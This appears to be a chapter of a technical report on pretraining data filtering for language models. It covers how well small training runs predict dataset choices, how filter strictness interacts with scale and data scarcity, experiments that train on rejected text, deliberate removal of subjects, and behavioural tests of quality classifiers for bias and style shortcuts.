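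In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem at a modest scale by training their largest models on every dataset in the comparison, including those that had lost in the small runs.

### How often small models pick the right dataset

The team prepared 25 datasets from public corpora. Some had little in common, such as C4 and DCLM's corpus. Others differed only in a filter's threshold. For example, one kept the top 10% of pages as ranked by a reproduction of DCLM's classifier, and another kept the top 20%. For each dataset, the team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, on 100 tokens per parameter. They trained each combination of dataset and size with three seeds, which produced 1,050 models and took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips.

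Their main measure, decision accuracy, is the share of pairs of datasets for which the small models correctly predict which dataset will do better at the target size. The winner of each pair is the dataset with the higher average benchmark score over three models of 1 billion parameters. There are 300 pairs, and guessing would get about half of them right. If no two datasets tie, the measure is a rescaled version of Kendall's coefficient, τ:

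decision accuracy = (1 + τ)/2.

Ranking the datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models gave a decision accuracy of about 80%, which corresponds to a τ of 0.6. Each small run used about a fiftieth of the compute of a run at the target size.

The 80% is an average over easy and hard choices. If small models correctly ranked 90% of 200 pairs of very different datasets and 60% of 100 pairs of similar ones, the average would be 80%. A developer choosing between two competent classifiers probably faces one of the harder choices.

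Some of the errors come from noise in the large runs, which can make a correct prediction count as wrong. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points on most tasks for some datasets. With that much noise, a dataset that is truly 2 points better than another would score higher only 76% of the time with a single full-size run on each, and 89% of the time with the average of three.

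Decision accuracy also depends heavily on the benchmark. Small models predicted results on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with about 100,000 times less compute than the target run. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, required much larger runs. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions stayed near chance until the team used partly trained versions of the target models.

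*Signal and Noise* (2025) explains much of this difference using the same collection of models. For each benchmark, it divides the spread of scores between datasets (the signal) by the variation among the last five saved versions of a model (the noise). This ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither the signal nor the noise alone predicted it. A developer can calculate the ratio from small runs and drop the benchmarks where it is low.

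Changing how a benchmark is scored can also help. A small model may fail every programming problem whatever its training data, so counting correct answers can't show which data is better. But the probability the model gives to a correct program can still rise when the data improves. When Magnusson and colleagues used this probability in the small runs, decision accuracy on two programming benchmarks rose from about chance to 80%. Accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks stayed near chance, so small runs of this kind could not have shown which filter was better for mathematics.

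### Fitting a curve instead of ranking at one size

Unlike a ranking of models at one size, a curve fitted to several sizes can in principle predict a crossover, in which a dataset that does worse in small models does better in large ones. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight methods that fit such curves. Their standard version first fits each dataset's loss as a function of compute, then benchmark accuracy as an S-shaped function of loss, and extends both curves to the target size.

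None of the eight methods chose between datasets better than ranking them at a single size with the same compute. Most of the methods that first predict loss missed the final accuracy by about 3 points on average, which is enough to reverse the order of many close pairs. The team often saw the datasets' curves cross, though it was hard to tell real crossovers from noise. Still, the success of simple ranking suggests that crossovers seldom decide a comparison over this range of sizes.

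Methods that predict benchmark scores from loss can also give different results depending on the validation text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another public corpus. They did equally well on HellaSwag when matched by loss on C4 text, but the C4 models did much better when matched by loss on programming code. C4's rule against curly brackets had removed much of its code, so its models probably had to be much better at English to reach the same loss on code. On CoQA, which tests questions about a passage, changing the validation text reversed which corpus looked better.

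Other experiments, with different gaps in model size, suggest that small runs are useful but imperfect predictors. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) trained models of 57 million and 760 million parameters on a range of datasets. The small models' losses were highly correlated with the large models' losses, although the small models used 175 times less compute. The correlation varied with the test text and the size of the small model.

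*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared seven selections of examples for training a model further after pretraining. It tested them on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Of the 21 possible pairs of selections, 17 ranked in the same order with both models. The two worst selections scored almost the same with the smaller model, at 25.7 and 25.9, but 44.5 and 39.5 with the larger one. A tie between two filters in small runs is therefore weak evidence that the choice won't matter in a large one.

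### The objection to identical settings

Magnusson and colleagues gave every dataset the same training settings at each model size, as the usual ablation protocol requires. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that before a large run, developers tune the settings to suit the data they have chosen. Developers therefore need the dataset that produces the best model after tuning, which may not be the one that does best with settings fixed in advance.

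The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes a model's weights, was the most important setting. Wang and colleagues compared DCLM's corpus with a version from which stricter rules had removed more repetitive text. They trained 125-million-parameter models on each, using three seeds and two similar, commonly used learning rates. DCLM's corpus gave a lower loss and higher benchmark scores at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the slightly higher one. A developer who tried only one of these rates would not have seen that the result depended on it.

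The team explains the reversal with a simplified account of a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

Δ*L* ≈ −*ηa* + ½*η*²*b*.

Here *a* measures how well a step that reduces the loss on the training text also reduces it on the validation text. The first-order term, −*ηa*, is the improvement from moving in a useful direction. The second-order term, ½*η*²*b*, accounts for the curvature of the loss, which can make a long step overshoot. It grows with the square of the learning rate, so it matters little at low rates but can determine the ranking at higher ones.

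Suppose dataset A has *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, and dataset B has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0098 and B by about 0.0080, so A looks better. At a rate of 0.2, A lowers it by 0.12 and B by 0.14, so B looks better.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. These models perform poorly because they learn so slowly, but the developer only needs to rank them. The team proves a result for random-feature models, which are simple networks in which only the last layer learns. If the network is wide enough and the learning rate low enough, the datasets will very probably rank in the same order as they would in an infinitely wide network. Language models are far more complicated, so the evidence for using the method on them comes mainly from experiments.

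These experiments covered 23 datasets and more than 20,000 training runs. The team tuned the large models separately for each dataset, trying six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, a setting that keeps weights from growing too large. It then compared how the datasets ranked in the tuned large models with how they ranked in the small ones. When the small models were trained at standard learning rates, the Spearman correlation between the rankings was below 0.75 for all three types of small model. At very low rates, it was above 0.92 for all three. It was above 0.95 between one of the small models and a target model of 1 billion parameters.

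These figures are easier to compare with those from *DataDecide* when converted to decision accuracies. If the results follow bell-shaped distributions, a Spearman correlation of 0.75 means that about 78% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.95 means about 90%. The two teams' overall results at standard learning rates may therefore be fairly similar, although they used different datasets and only one team tuned its large models. But Wang and colleagues' overall correlation at standard rates hides much worse results on many individual validation sets and benchmarks, where correlations were near zero or negative.

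At very low learning rates, the team explains, a dataset's rank depends largely on how closely its text resembles the validation text. A filter that favours text like the validation set could therefore do very well even if that set poorly represents the model's intended uses. Lowering the learning rate makes the ranking more stable, but the developer still has to choose validation text that represents those uses.

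The largest models in both studies had only about 1 billion parameters. Beam's pretraining used roughly 4,700 times as much compute as the largest runs in *DataDecide*, counting only the parameters active for each token. Wang and colleagues also trained on each document only once, so their results don't show whether low learning rates give the right ranking when a strict filter forces a model to repeat its data.

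### How the best amount of filtering changes with scale

A strict filter can look better in a short training run than in a long one, because the long run may have to repeat the remaining text many times. Small runs may therefore be poor predictors of how strict a filter should be, even if they predict well which classifier ranks pages best.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether a large enough model would do better with no filter. They randomly sampled about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters from DCLM's published code. The RefinedWeb and DCLM pipelines include several of the simpler rules.

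| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Removal of repetitive pages | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| Full DCLM pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

The team trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version and on the unfiltered pool, repeating the text for as long as training kept helping. It then compared the lowest loss the models could reach on each version, however much compute they used. The validation text came from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of texts written by a language model. All three are much cleaner than raw web pages, so the test didn't obviously favour the unfiltered pool.

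With 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered pool seemed unlikely ever to beat those trained on data from any of the four looser filters. With 330 million or more, they beat those from all five filters after enough training. The unfiltered pool was the worst of the six datasets on a small compute budget, so a developer who relied on small models and short runs would have rejected the dataset that was best on the largest budget.

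The DCLM version had only 14 million tokens, so it may have done worse than the unfiltered pool because it had too little text. The researchers repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-filtered text, more than was left after filtering with the RefinedWeb rules. The unfiltered pool still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

Mohri and colleagues also added useless or damaged text to the pool. Documents made of random strings hurt small models, but the harm shrank as the models grew. Web documents with their words in random order eventually helped. With 330 million parameters and about 11 billion tokens of training, models trained on the pool plus shuffled text overtook those trained on the pool alone, except when the shuffled text was eight times the size of the pool. They suggest that large models, unlike small ones, have enough capacity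 to learn from bad text without disturbing what they learn from good text.

### How much the result depends on scarce data

Models trained on the unfiltered pool did better than those trained on the RefinedWeb version only after long training, and the required length grew rapidly with the amount of text. Mohri and colleagues measured how long a model of 1 billion parameters had to train on the unfiltered pool to beat the best result from the RefinedWeb version. It took about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through a pool of 2 billion, and ten through a pool of 10 billion. Training for that last length on only the filtered text would mean repeating it about 77 times. A model of 80 million parameters trained on the unfiltered text beat the best filtered result with the smallest pool but never with the largest.

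The finding therefore applies to developers who have used up their good text and still have compute to spare. If a developer can fill the run with fresh filtered text, these experiments give little reason to add worse pages. Between these extremes, the choice depends on whether another pass through good text adds more than a first pass through mediocre text. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work finding that repeating text helps less after about four passes.

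The researchers estimate that the full 240-trillion-token pool behind DCLM would start to outperform its RefinedWeb version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, a two-thousandth as much, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. Two methods of extrapolation gave nearly the same estimate, but both extrapolate from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one at least 24,000 times larger. The researchers also didn't test sparse models like Beam, and a small sample of the web contains fewer duplicates than the whole. They expect filtering to remain important when compute is limited.

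Reflection found a change in the same direction while choosing how much English web text to use for Beam. It had divided the text into 20 tiers by quality score, each with 5% of the tokens. Test runs drew evenly from the top few tiers, repeating text as needed to fill a fixed budget. Keeping the top three tiers (15% of the text) worked best at the smallest scale, while keeping the top six (30%) worked best at the largest scales.

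Beam's own run would be much longer than any of these, so Reflection kept the top nine tiers, or 45%. They held about 6.7 trillion of the 14.9 trillion tokens of English web text the company had at this stage. If Reflection had relied on the result from its smallest models, it would have kept only the top three tiers, which held about 2.2 trillion tokens, or a third as much text.

Reflection generally shrinks the stock of text for its small runs so that they repeat text as often as the final run will, a method it calls data-limited subsampling. If the runs on quality tiers used this method, more repetition at larger scales can't explain why the best share doubled. Larger models may suffer more from the same amount of repetition, or gain more from mediocre text. Mohri and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since larger models needed fewer passes before the unfiltered pool won. But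 random variation could have moved the best setting by a tier or so. Reflection's choice of nine tiers is also an extrapolation, since the best number in these tests never exceeded six.

### Which decisions small runs can support

Developers can reasonably use small runs to reject clearly inferior data, and to choose between classifiers that keep the same amount of text if the gap between them is large. Reflection's comparison with DCLM's classifier, which found a 35% gain in compute efficiency, meets these conditions. Even then, developers should check that the result holds at a different learning rate.

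When filters are closer in quality, small runs are better for choosing a shortlist than a single winner. A developer could test the best three or four of 20 filters at a larger scale, including one that did slightly worse than the leaders. Wang and colleagues found that, with standard learning rates, the best dataset on a very short list could have a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset overall. The gap was much smaller with low learning rates.

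Small runs are least reliable for choosing a threshold, because the best threshold depends on model size and the amount of text available. Matching the amount of repetition removes one source of error, but the developer still needs results from several model sizes to see whether the best threshold changes with size.

To measure how the best filter strictness depends on data scarcity and model size, researchers could vary all three separately. They could use one classifier to keep the top 10%, 20%, 45% or all of a web corpus, then train models of about 7 billion parameters on 276 billion tokens each, as in DCLM's largest tests. They would do this with two corpus sizes. With 2.76 trillion tokens, even the strictest filter would leave enough text to train without repetition, while with 276 billion, the model would see the remaining text ten times. Testing every combination with three learning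 rates and three seeds would take 72 large runs. At DCLM's 7,300 chip-hours per run, that is about 526,000 chip-hours, or two-thirds of what *DataDecide* used. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with much smaller models, matching the amount of repetition.

If the small models ranked the four thresholds correctly for both corpora, developers could reasonably choose thresholds from small runs that match the full run's repetition, at least for models of up to 7 billion parameters. If the best threshold became looser in larger models even when no text repeated, matching repetition would not be enough, and developers would have to estimate the trend from several model sizes. They would also have to test the predicted threshold, along with a stricter and a looser one, in the largest runs their budgets allowed.

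## What do models learn from the documents a filter removes?

Developers can find out how much a model would have learned from the documents a filter rejects by training a model on them and testing it. Reading the documents shows only what the filter removed. The table shows three ways to run such a test and what developers can learn from each.

| Design | Question |
|---|---|
| Train one model on accepted text and another on the same number of tokens of rejected text | Did the filter choose the better documents? |
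| Train one model on the full pool and another on the filtered pool | Is the model better off without the rejected documents? |
| Put back one category of rejected documents at a time | Which kinds of document should the filter have kept? |

The text a filter rejects may be worse on average than the text it accepts, but still worth adding once the accepted text runs out. Mohri and colleagues found this for large models after long training. The rejected text may also be mostly spam but contain nearly all the good pages on some subject.

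### Making the comparison fair

Duplicates can distort the result. If the rejected pile holds ten copies of every page, 10 billion tokens of it contain only 1 billion tokens of distinct text, so the developer should deduplicate both piles the same way. Duplicates are easy to miss in a small sample. If every page in a pool has one duplicate, only about 1% of the pages in a random 1% sample will have their duplicate in the sample too.

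Rejected pages are often unusually short or long, so the developer should match the accepted and rejected samples by number of tokens rather than documents. The samples should also have a similar spread of lengths, because short pages give a model little training on long passages. They should match in subject and format too, because Wettig and colleagues traced much of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's benefit to those two factors. To learn whether a filter picks the better of two chemistry pages, the developer has to compare accepted chemistry pages with rejected ones.

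A random-removal control separates the effect of having less text, and so repeating more of it, from the effect of the filter's choices. If the filter removes 30% of the pool, the developer trains a third model after removing a random 30%. The difference in scores then splits into two parts:

filtered − full = (filtered − random) + (random − full).

Suppose the model trained on the full pool scores 40.0, the one trained on the filtered pool 40.5, and the control 39.2. The filter's choice of documents raised the score by 1.3 points, but the loss of text lowered it by 0.8, leaving a net gain of half a point.

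### Training on high and low scores

Few published studies appear to train models directly on rejected text. Penedo and colleagues did, and found that text removed by deduplication gave a better model than the text that was kept. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared ordinary quality filters with inverse filters, which remove the high-scoring documents instead. The ordinary filters improved results on nearly all tasks, even though they left less text. Unexpectedly, both kinds of filter made models more likely to generate toxic text, so a single quality score could not explain everything the models had learned.

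Nait Saada and colleagues came closer to a full comparison. They divided a web corpus into bands by classifier score, trained models on different bands, and tested each model on every band. The models were the same size and trained for the same number of steps, and the amounts of text were chosen so that no model trained on the same text twice.

Let *L*(*A*, *B*) be the loss on text *B* of a model trained on text *A*. High-scoring text *H* makes low-scoring text *R* unnecessary if

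*L*(*H*, *R*) ≤ *L*(*R*, *R*).

If a model trained on high-scoring text predicts low-scoring text at least as well as a model trained on the low-scoring text does, a developer with enough high-scoring text would have no reason to train on the rest.

The team first tried this test on corpora in which it had shuffled the tokens of some documents. Models trained on mixtures with less shuffled text generally did better, even when tested on mixtures with more of it, except for the model trained on no shuffled text. When the team used the classifier's scores to define quality, it found no such pattern. Models therefore learned something from low-scoring text that they had not learned from high-scoring text. They may have learned only the style and vocabulary of those pages, because the test measures how well a model predicts the pages, not whether it can do anything useful.

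In another experiment, the team divided the trusted documents that had served as the classifier's positive examples into ten groups by score. Stricter filtering lowered the models' loss on the highest-scoring group but sharply raised it on the lowest, even though the team had used those documents as examples of good text. Accuracy on school science questions improved. Nait Saada and colleagues think the overall effect is beneficial because the lowest-scoring trusted documents resemble ordinary web pages and are probably of lower quality. A developer could check their quality by reading them.

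### When rejected text does harm

Mohri and colleagues argue that large models can tolerate irrelevant text but not false text that looks reliable. A model trained often enough on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn the wrong capital. To estimate how common such text is, they searched Common Crawl for keywords from MMLU questions and asked a language model whether each document supported or contradicted the answer. For astronomy, the averages were 2.03 supporting documents and 0.14 contradicting ones. Supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one in all four subjects they examined. This was a brief check of the unfiltered crawl, and the ratio could be worse in the part a particular filter rejects.

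Added text can also do harm that doesn't show up in an average. Mohri and colleagues' shuffled web pages eventually helped their larger models overall, but gave no advantage on the first token of each document, where the model has no earlier words from which to tell whether the text is shuffled.

### Removing a subject on purpose

If researchers deliberately remove a subject from the training data, they know which ability the model should lose and can see whether their tests detect the loss. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology relevant to weapons, which they wanted to keep out of openly released models.

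A language model drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strict filter removed any document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A looser version used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage. It removed only 4.96% of documents and replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

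The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using either filtered or unfiltered data. The models trained on filtered data repeated a little text to reach that total. If the removed documents were of average length, these models made about 1.09 passes through the remaining text, too few for repetition to matter much.

A model that knew nothing about the subject could score 46% on the usual four-option multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer. The team had trained the unfiltered model until it scored 50%, only four points higher. To measure the lost knowledge, the team kept only the 868 questions that three other models had not guessed from the options alone. It also built a set of 1,076 questions on which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

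On this second set, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing, and they did worse than the unfiltered model on the 868 multiple-choice questions. They showed no apparent decline on 53 MMLU topics outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading. Having less text can't plausibly explain this pattern, because removing a random 8.42% of documents would have left more than 91% of those on the subject. A developer who removed the same documents by accident and ran only the general tests would have seen no loss.

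### Leaks and collateral damage

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used a classifier to remove medical documents from FineWeb-Edu. The classifier had an AUC of 0.98, but at the threshold with the best F1 score, 15% of medical documents would have stayed in the corpus. To remove 99% of them, the team had to cut 20% of all tokens, and only 45% of the removed documents were medical.

If document lengths were about average, these figures imply that medical text made up roughly 0.45 × 20%/0.99, or 9%, of the corpus. In removing nearly all of it, the filter also removed non-medical text amounting to about 11% of the corpus. The largest model's roughly 20 billion training tokens would still have included more than 20 million tokens of medical text, or roughly 300 million at the best-F1 threshold.

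A model may learn a lot about a filtered subject from the few documents the filter misses. Glarou and Jaggi cite earlier work by Shilov and colleagues, who found that a model's loss on a filtered subject drops quickly when even a few documents get through. By the same reasoning, a filter that wrongly rejects 85% of the pages on a subject may do less damage than the rejection rate suggests, because the model can learn much from the remaining 15%.

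To measure how filtering affects abilities, the team trained models on filtered and unfiltered data and compared their loss on correct answers. The table shows how much filtering changed the loss, in natural-log units. The last column covers ordinary text that the filter accepts.

| Parameters | Medical questions | Biology questions | Other questions | Accepted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
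| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| 1.03 billion | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

For the largest model, the typical probability of each token in a correct answer fell by a factor of about 3.6 in medicine and 1.6 in biology. The team had defined biology as a separate subject and wanted to preserve it. They pretrained each model only once, but the filter made the models worse at biology at all four sizes. Loss on accepted text improved slightly, so a developer who checked only that loss would have missed the damage.

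A model's loss on a domain's text is an incomplete measure of what it knows about that domain. Further training on about 120,000 tokens of medical papers brought the filtered 521-million-parameter model's loss on such papers back to that of the unfiltered model. But its loss on medical questions did not improve and was still 1.54 higher than the unfiltered model's. The model had apparently learned how medical papers are written without recovering the facts.

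### Rescuing part of a document

A filter can also lose good text by rejecting a whole page for a fault in one line. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) compared pipelines that removed whole documents with one that relied more on removing single lines. They trained models of 530 million parameters on 10.6 billion tokens from each pipeline and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks.

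| Pipeline | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Web address and language checks only | 42.4 billion | 41.76 |
| Whole-document filters, including a list of offensive words | 23.4 billion | 44.24 |
| Whole-document filters with some line removal | 21.0 billion | 44.68 |
| FLUX, with no word list and more line removal | 27.2 billion | 45.45 |

FLUX dropped C4's word list and instead removed lines containing the same kinds of unwanted text. It still rejected a page if this removed more than 5% of the page's tokens. FLUX kept 16% more text than the whole-document filters, and the model trained on its output scored 1.2 points higher. All four models trained on the same number of tokens, and none needed to repeat text, so the gain came from the content of the text and not its quantity.

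The developers tested their own pipeline, and they added six new line-removal rules when they dropped the word list. The result supports the combined changes but doesn't show how much harm the word list had done. They could measure that by putting the list back into the final pipeline and changing nothing else.

In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and Golovneva (2025) had a language model rewrite low-quality documents. Adding the rewritten text to filtered web text raised the average score on 22 tasks by 1.0 points for models with 1 billion parameters, 1.3 for 3 billion and 2.5 for 7 billion. About 82% of the added text came from documents that the filter would otherwise have discarded. However, the rewriting model may have added facts and clearer explanations, so the gains don't measure what models would have learned from the original pages. Training on the same pages without rewriting them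 would help to separate the effect of the pages from the effect of the rewriting.

### Restoring 1% of a corpus

Suppose a developer sorts the documents a filter rejected into 20 categories and trains models at DCLM's smallest scale, on 8.2 billion tokens each. The baseline model trains only on accepted text. For each category, the developer trains another model after replacing a random 1% of the accepted text with 82 million tokens from that category, so the length of training stays the same. For a control model, the developer replaces 1% with a random sample of all the rejected documents.

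The developer also holds back some documents from each category as a validation set and removes any copies of them from the training text. The next table gives made-up results for five categories, in bits per byte, averaged over three seeds.

| Restored category | Share of baseline corpus | Baseline loss on that category | Loss after restoring 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 12% | 0.820 | 0.819 |
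| Recipes | 2% | 0.790 | 0.786 |
| Tables of measurements | 0.05% | 0.980 | 0.900 |
| Program code | 0.01% | 0.910 | 0.640 |
| Spam | 0.1% | 1.150 | 0.950 |

If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.003, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 0.003 × √(2/3), or about 0.0024. The change for news is well within the noise, and the change for recipes is too small to be sure of. The drop of 0.270 for code is more than 100 times the standard error and shows that the filter had removed nearly everything from which the model could learn to predict code.

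This would not have been visible in the overall average loss. If code made up 0.5% of a general validation set, restoring code to the training data would lower the overall loss by only about 0.001, less than the variation between seeds.

Loss also drops a lot on spam, because a model gets better at predicting almost any kind of text after seeing some of it. The developer therefore needs evidence that the category is worth learning. For code, this could be the probability that the model gives to correct programs, which Magnusson and colleagues found informative even in small models. For tables, it could be the model's accuracy on questions that require reading a value from a row and column.

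If the developer has enough accepted text in a category, another run can add 1% of that text instead. If extra accepted recipes help no more than rejected ones, the filter is separating equally useful pages and could be less strict with recipes.

### What it costs and what it misses

With three seeds for each of the 20 categories, the baseline and the control, the experiment takes 66 runs. At 26 chip-hours each, that is about 1,700 chip-hours, less than a quarter of one run at DCLM's largest scale. The developer can cut this to 18 runs, or about 470 chip-hours, by first restoring all 20 categories together and then testing separately only the three whose validation losses fell furthest. The separate runs are still necessary because training on one category can lower the loss on another, as mathematics might for code.

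A comparison as large as the one in *Deep Ignorance* takes far more compute than a small one. Training each 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about 14,500 chip-hours at DCLM's speed. Small runs are enough to detect that a filter has almost eliminated a kind of text, but they may not show the loss of an ability that only larger models acquire.

At any size, a developer can only tell that a model has lost an ability by testing for it. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with questions on the subject they removed, and Glarou and Jaggi used separate questions on biology. FineWeb's benchmarks did not test programming, so they would not have shown a gain in it even if the developers had restored the pages with curly brackets.

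Developers can guess less about which abilities to test if they use software to group the rejected documents by similarity and hold back a validation set from each group. A large drop in loss after restoring a group would then point them to a kind of text nobody had thought to look for. Someone would still have to read the group to decide whether the model needs it, and developers could miss a rare subject scattered among many groups.

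## Does a classifier measure what its name says?

The FineWeb-Edu classifier is meant to measure educational value. But educational pages tend to share other features, such as headings, correct spelling and a neutral tone, and the classifier may give a page a higher score for those features even if it teaches nothing. Training a model on rejected text can show that a filter removes something useful, but not which feature of a page lowered its score.

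Developers can test what a classifier measures with paired inputs, which are two versions of a text that differ in only one respect. Suppose a page about the tides scores 3.2, and the same page with a typing error in every sentence scores 2.1. Nothing else has changed, so the errors caused the drop. Comparing tidy pages with different, untidy pages would give much weaker evidence, because the tidy pages might also be longer or better explained.

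Nait Saada and colleagues found that one classifier had learned to use length as a shortcut, giving shorter pages higher scores. Its positive examples came from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers that are shorter than most web documents. Changing the lengths of the positive examples did not remove the preference. It disappeared only when the team chose shorter negative examples to match the positive ones.

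### How behavioural test suites work

Software engineers often test a program by giving it inputs and checking its outputs, without examining its code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts this approach to language models in a method called CheckList. Many of its examples test sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with a known answer. For example, "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not count as negative, yet classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon each got at least 90% of such sentences wrong. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the result. Google's classifier failed 20.8% of the tests that replaced one place name with another in messages to airlines. A directional test makes a change that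 should move the result in a known direction. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make a message more positive, but it raised the score from Google's classifier by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

Invariance and directional tests don't require a correct label for the original text, because they check only how the output changes when the text is edited. They are useful for web pages because people often disagree about a page's quality but can still agree that changing a pupil's name shouldn't affect it.

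*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a suite of 3,728 short cases for testing classifiers that detect hate speech. The team wrote each non-hateful case by making a minimal change to a hateful one, such as turning "I hate immigrants" into "I love immigrants". Five people labelled every case, and the team dropped any case where fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

To decide what to test, the team reviewed research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Several of them worried that moderation software would flag people who quote hateful remarks to condemn them. In the tests, Perspective, a commercial classifier from Google's Jigsaw, flagged every direct threat but correctly passed only 15.6% of the cases that quoted hate to denounce it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages.

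### Writing pairs for a quality classifier

Developers can adapt the same three types of test to a quality classifier. In the made-up examples below, each sentence stands for a full page, and the rest of the page is identical in both versions.

| Test | First version | Second version | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | A clear lesson on the tides | The same words in random order | First passes, second fails |
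| Name | Emma shares 12 oranges among four friends | Kwame shares 12 oranges among four friends | Same score |
| Country | Pupils in Norway measured the rain each day | Pupils in Nigeria measured the rain each day | Same score |
| Dialect | They are usually on the water by six | They be on the water by six | Same score |
| Factual error | The Moon's gravity is the main cause of tides | The Moon's light is the main cause of tides | Second scores lower |

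A swap must not change anything else that matters. Replacing Norway with Nigeria would make a page about fjords false, so a lower score would not show a bias against Nigeria. The swap must also be in the part of the page that the classifier processes, which is at most 512 tokens for FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

The developer also has to decide what the classifier should measure. FineWeb-Edu's instructions to its annotator, for example, don't mention factual accuracy, so a classifier that gives a page the same score with and without an error may be following them correctly. Comparing the two scores would still show a developer who had assumed that educational pages were accurate that accuracy needs a separate check.

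### What unpaired comparisons leave open

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined how 16 filters treat African American Language, a variety of English used by many Black Americans. They compared web documents that a dialect classifier had assigned to this variety with documents it had assigned to White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the documents assigned to African American Language.

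This is evidence of a disparity, but the documents differed in more than dialect. Those in African American Language were about a third shorter on average. The dialect classifier was also unreliable. In a separate check on C4, native speakers reviewed documents that it had rated at least 90% likely to be in the dialect, and found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the misidentified documents were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which a filter might reject for good reason. Subject matter can also cause disparities. *AboutMe* (2024) found that quality filters favoured subjects such as news and media, and therefore text associated with some social roles over others.

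Matched texts make it easier to isolate the effect of dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models, which score answers during the training of AI assistants, on versions of the same texts in two varieties of English. All 17 predicted people's preferences less accurately when the texts were in African American Language. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. Reward models do a different job from web filters, so developers still need to test the filters on matched texts.

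Native speakers should write or check the dialect pairs. Deas and colleagues had native speakers judge C4 texts with features of African American Language, and the judges thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts, and many exaggerated the dialect. A language model asked to write the second version of a page might also exaggerate it, and the test would then measure how the classifier responds to exaggerated dialect.

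### Rewriting 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 random documents from FineWeb and had a large language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. They told the model to keep every fact, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each document with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two classifiers from the Nemotron-CC project, each named after the model that labelled its training examples.

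| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rejected originals whose rewrites passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral labels | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron labels | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but the detailed results give 6% for that classifier and about 7% for the one trained on Mixtral's labels. The 6% figure is probably right, and it is still large for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of FineWeb's text.

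One of the originals was a chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave it 0.52. In the rewritten version, "a user" had prepared "a notable cup of tea", and the score rose to 2.76. That rounds to the threshold of 3, so the review would have entered the corpus although it was no more educational than before. The researchers sorted documents into 26 subject categories, and the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every one.

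Some reward for style is intentional, because the annotator's instructions mention clear writing and good organisation. A badly organised lesson may deserve a higher score once someone reorganises it. The tea review is a stronger example of a fault, because improving its presentation added no educational content.

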